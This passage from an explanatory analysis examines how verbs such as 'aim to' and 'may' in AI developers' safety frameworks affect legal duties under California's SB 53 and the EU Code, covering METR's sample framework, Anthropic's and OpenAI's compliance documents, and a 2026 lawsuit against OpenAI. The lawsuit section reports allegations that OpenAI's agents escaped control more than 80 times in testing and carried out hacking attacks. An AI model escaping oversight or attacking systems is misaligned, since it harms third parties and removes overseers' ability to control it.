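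In California, a hedge in a developer's framework can narrow the developer's duty to comply with it. Under the Code, a signatory that writes "we may assess this risk" still has any duty the Code creates to assess that risk, and the hedge may show that its framework is inadequate. But the Code still requires judgement, because it defines "state-of-the-art" as work at the forefront that "goes beyond best practice", and experts could disagree about what meets that definition. A "high-level" description of "planned" measures also leaves a company some room to be vague.

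METR's sample puts such duties into a company's voice. The passages below are from the August and November 2025 versions.

| Subject | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | "We will conduct lighter-touch" evaluations at several points, including each doubling of effective compute | Result |
| Full assessment of the most capable models on the market | "at least every six months, unless" one of three exceptions applies | Result, with listed exceptions |
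| Access for outside evaluators | "We provide independent external evaluators with access", unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer | Result, as a present-tense rule |
| Filters against help with cyberattacks (August) | "Best-effort refusal fine-tuning and input/output filtering" | Attempt |
| Identity checks when users' own data could raise chemical or biological capabilities (August) | "we may require KYC in such cases" (KYC means checking who a customer is) | Permissive |

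The six-month rule is a good example of how to write a qualifier because an official could investigate whether each exception applies. The company can skip the assessment if the model's capabilities, tendencies and uses have not changed since its last report to the AI Office, if a more capable model will replace it as the company's top model within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer. "We will reassess models as appropriate" would give the company much the same flexibility but leave the official with almost nothing to check.

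METR uses weaker wording mainly where the result is uncertain, as with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. The same August version is much stricter about chemical and biological weapons. Before releasing a model that reaches this risk tier, the company must verify that testers cannot find a universal jailbreak in "thousands of hours of red-teaming", so finding even one would block the release.

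METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers or safeguards. METR also warns that the sample may not fully comply with the rules and, in METR's view, does not reduce risks to acceptable levels. A developer can learn from the sample how to phrase a duty, but copying it would not show that the developer's safeguards are good enough.

The November version adds sections on internal-use risk reports and a change log, which match two of California's requirements. It also says the framework "aims to meet or exceed" both sets of rules. If a real company copied that sentence, its legal duties would not weaken, but it would be odd to introduce them by promising only to try to follow the law.

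### Two documents from one company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document in addition to their voluntary framework. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to detail its compliance plans. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released on 28 May 2026, addresses both California's act and the EU Code.

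One reason for separate documents is that the law and the companies define risk differently. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". California's definition starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of single incidents. A policy written only for existential threats could miss many events that the act covers.

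The legal duties behind the compliance documents can be set against matching passages in the voluntary ones.

| Subject | Voluntary wording | Duty under SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: explaining redactions | It will "aim to give a brief justification" | It "shall describe the character and justification", as far as secrecy allows | Firmer |
| Anthropic: outside review | It "will work toward a practice of seeking" public reviews | It must describe its approach and report how far outsiders took part | Firmer on disclosure; no duty to seek a review |
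| Anthropic: disclosing failures | It "may provide public notice" of a serious breach of its policy | It must report critical safety incidents to the state, but not every breach | Firmer for incidents; otherwise the same |
| OpenAI: revising the framework | It "expect[s] to further update" before any model becomes Critical | It "shall review and, as appropriate, update" at least yearly | Firmer on reviewing; still hedged on updating |
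| OpenAI: large-scale internal use | It must have safeguards against misalignment for some models | It must describe its approach and send the state risk summaries | Softer |

The act requires Anthropic to explain its redactions, not merely attempt to, in any document it publishes to comply with the act. If such a document contained 300 unexplained redactions, Anthropic would have to show that even a brief explanation would have revealed something it was entitled to protect. The difference matters less for the voluntary Risk Reports, because Anthropic does not necessarily publish those to comply with the act.

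In the OpenAI row on internal use, by contrast, the Preparedness Framework is stricter than the act. Whether that stricter rule is legally enforceable could therefore depend on whether OpenAI carried it into its compliance document. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The compliance document applies only the "relevant parts" of that framework, which the announcement does not list. OpenAI uses a firmer verb there about revisions, writing that "we will update the Frontier Governance Framework accordingly" as models and rules develop, though "accordingly" sets no date.

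A company may not be able to keep its voluntary document outside the act. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary documents both seem to fit that definition. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with all such protocols, whatever it calls them. The company could reply that the act requires only "a" framework, and that it has published one for this purpose.

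The reply is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, at least for early 2026. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements elsewhere. OpenAI announced its compliance document almost five months after the act took effect, so it presumably relied on the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. If the disputed rule about misalignment appears only in the Preparedness Framework, a similar release today might be harder to challenge under the act.

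The rule on misleading statements narrows this gap, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If Anthropic decided to stop producing Risk Reports but left "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" on its website, that sentence could be unlawful even if the duty to comply did not cover the voluntary policy.

A good reason to allow two documents is that Anthropic can then set itself ambitious safety goals in public without risking a penalty for each one it misses. If it had a single enforceable document, its lawyers might remove those goals. But with two documents, readers may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the state can enforce a company's firmest promise. Labeling each document clearly would help with this more than changing the verbs.

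### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general has not needed SB 53 to take a developer to court. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

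Some of the allegations still resemble the duties in SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public with assurances about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

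The older laws give the state some advantages over SB 53. The state is asking for a court order against OpenAI as well as money, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. The state can also base its case on assurances and internal policies without first proving that they belong to a "frontier AI framework".

Hedging its framework therefore protects a developer only partly. If a court finds that a company's testing created a public nuisance, the company can hardly defend itself by saying that it had only aimed to contain its models. Wording matters more to the claim that OpenAI misled people, since "we monitor our tests constantly" would be easier to prove misleading than "we aim to monitor our tests". SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a company could follow its framework exactly and still lose such a case.

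The dispute also illustrates how hard it could be to enforce "aim to" or "where feasible". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, but alleges that the company has answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". If the state's allegation is true, even an attorney general with subpoena powers can struggle to get the records needed to judge how hard a developer tried or what it could feasibly have done.

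As of early December 2026, no court ruling, penalty or official guidance seems to have addressed the verbs in a framework. The Midas Project's accusation in February raised the question most directly, but it has not led to any announced penalty under SB 53. The act may also change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked the state in August to strengthen it. According to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a separate bill to slow AI development.

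From 1 January 2027, state officials must publish annual reports on safety incidents and on whistleblower complaints under the act. The reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so they are unlikely to reveal which company broke which sentence of its framework.
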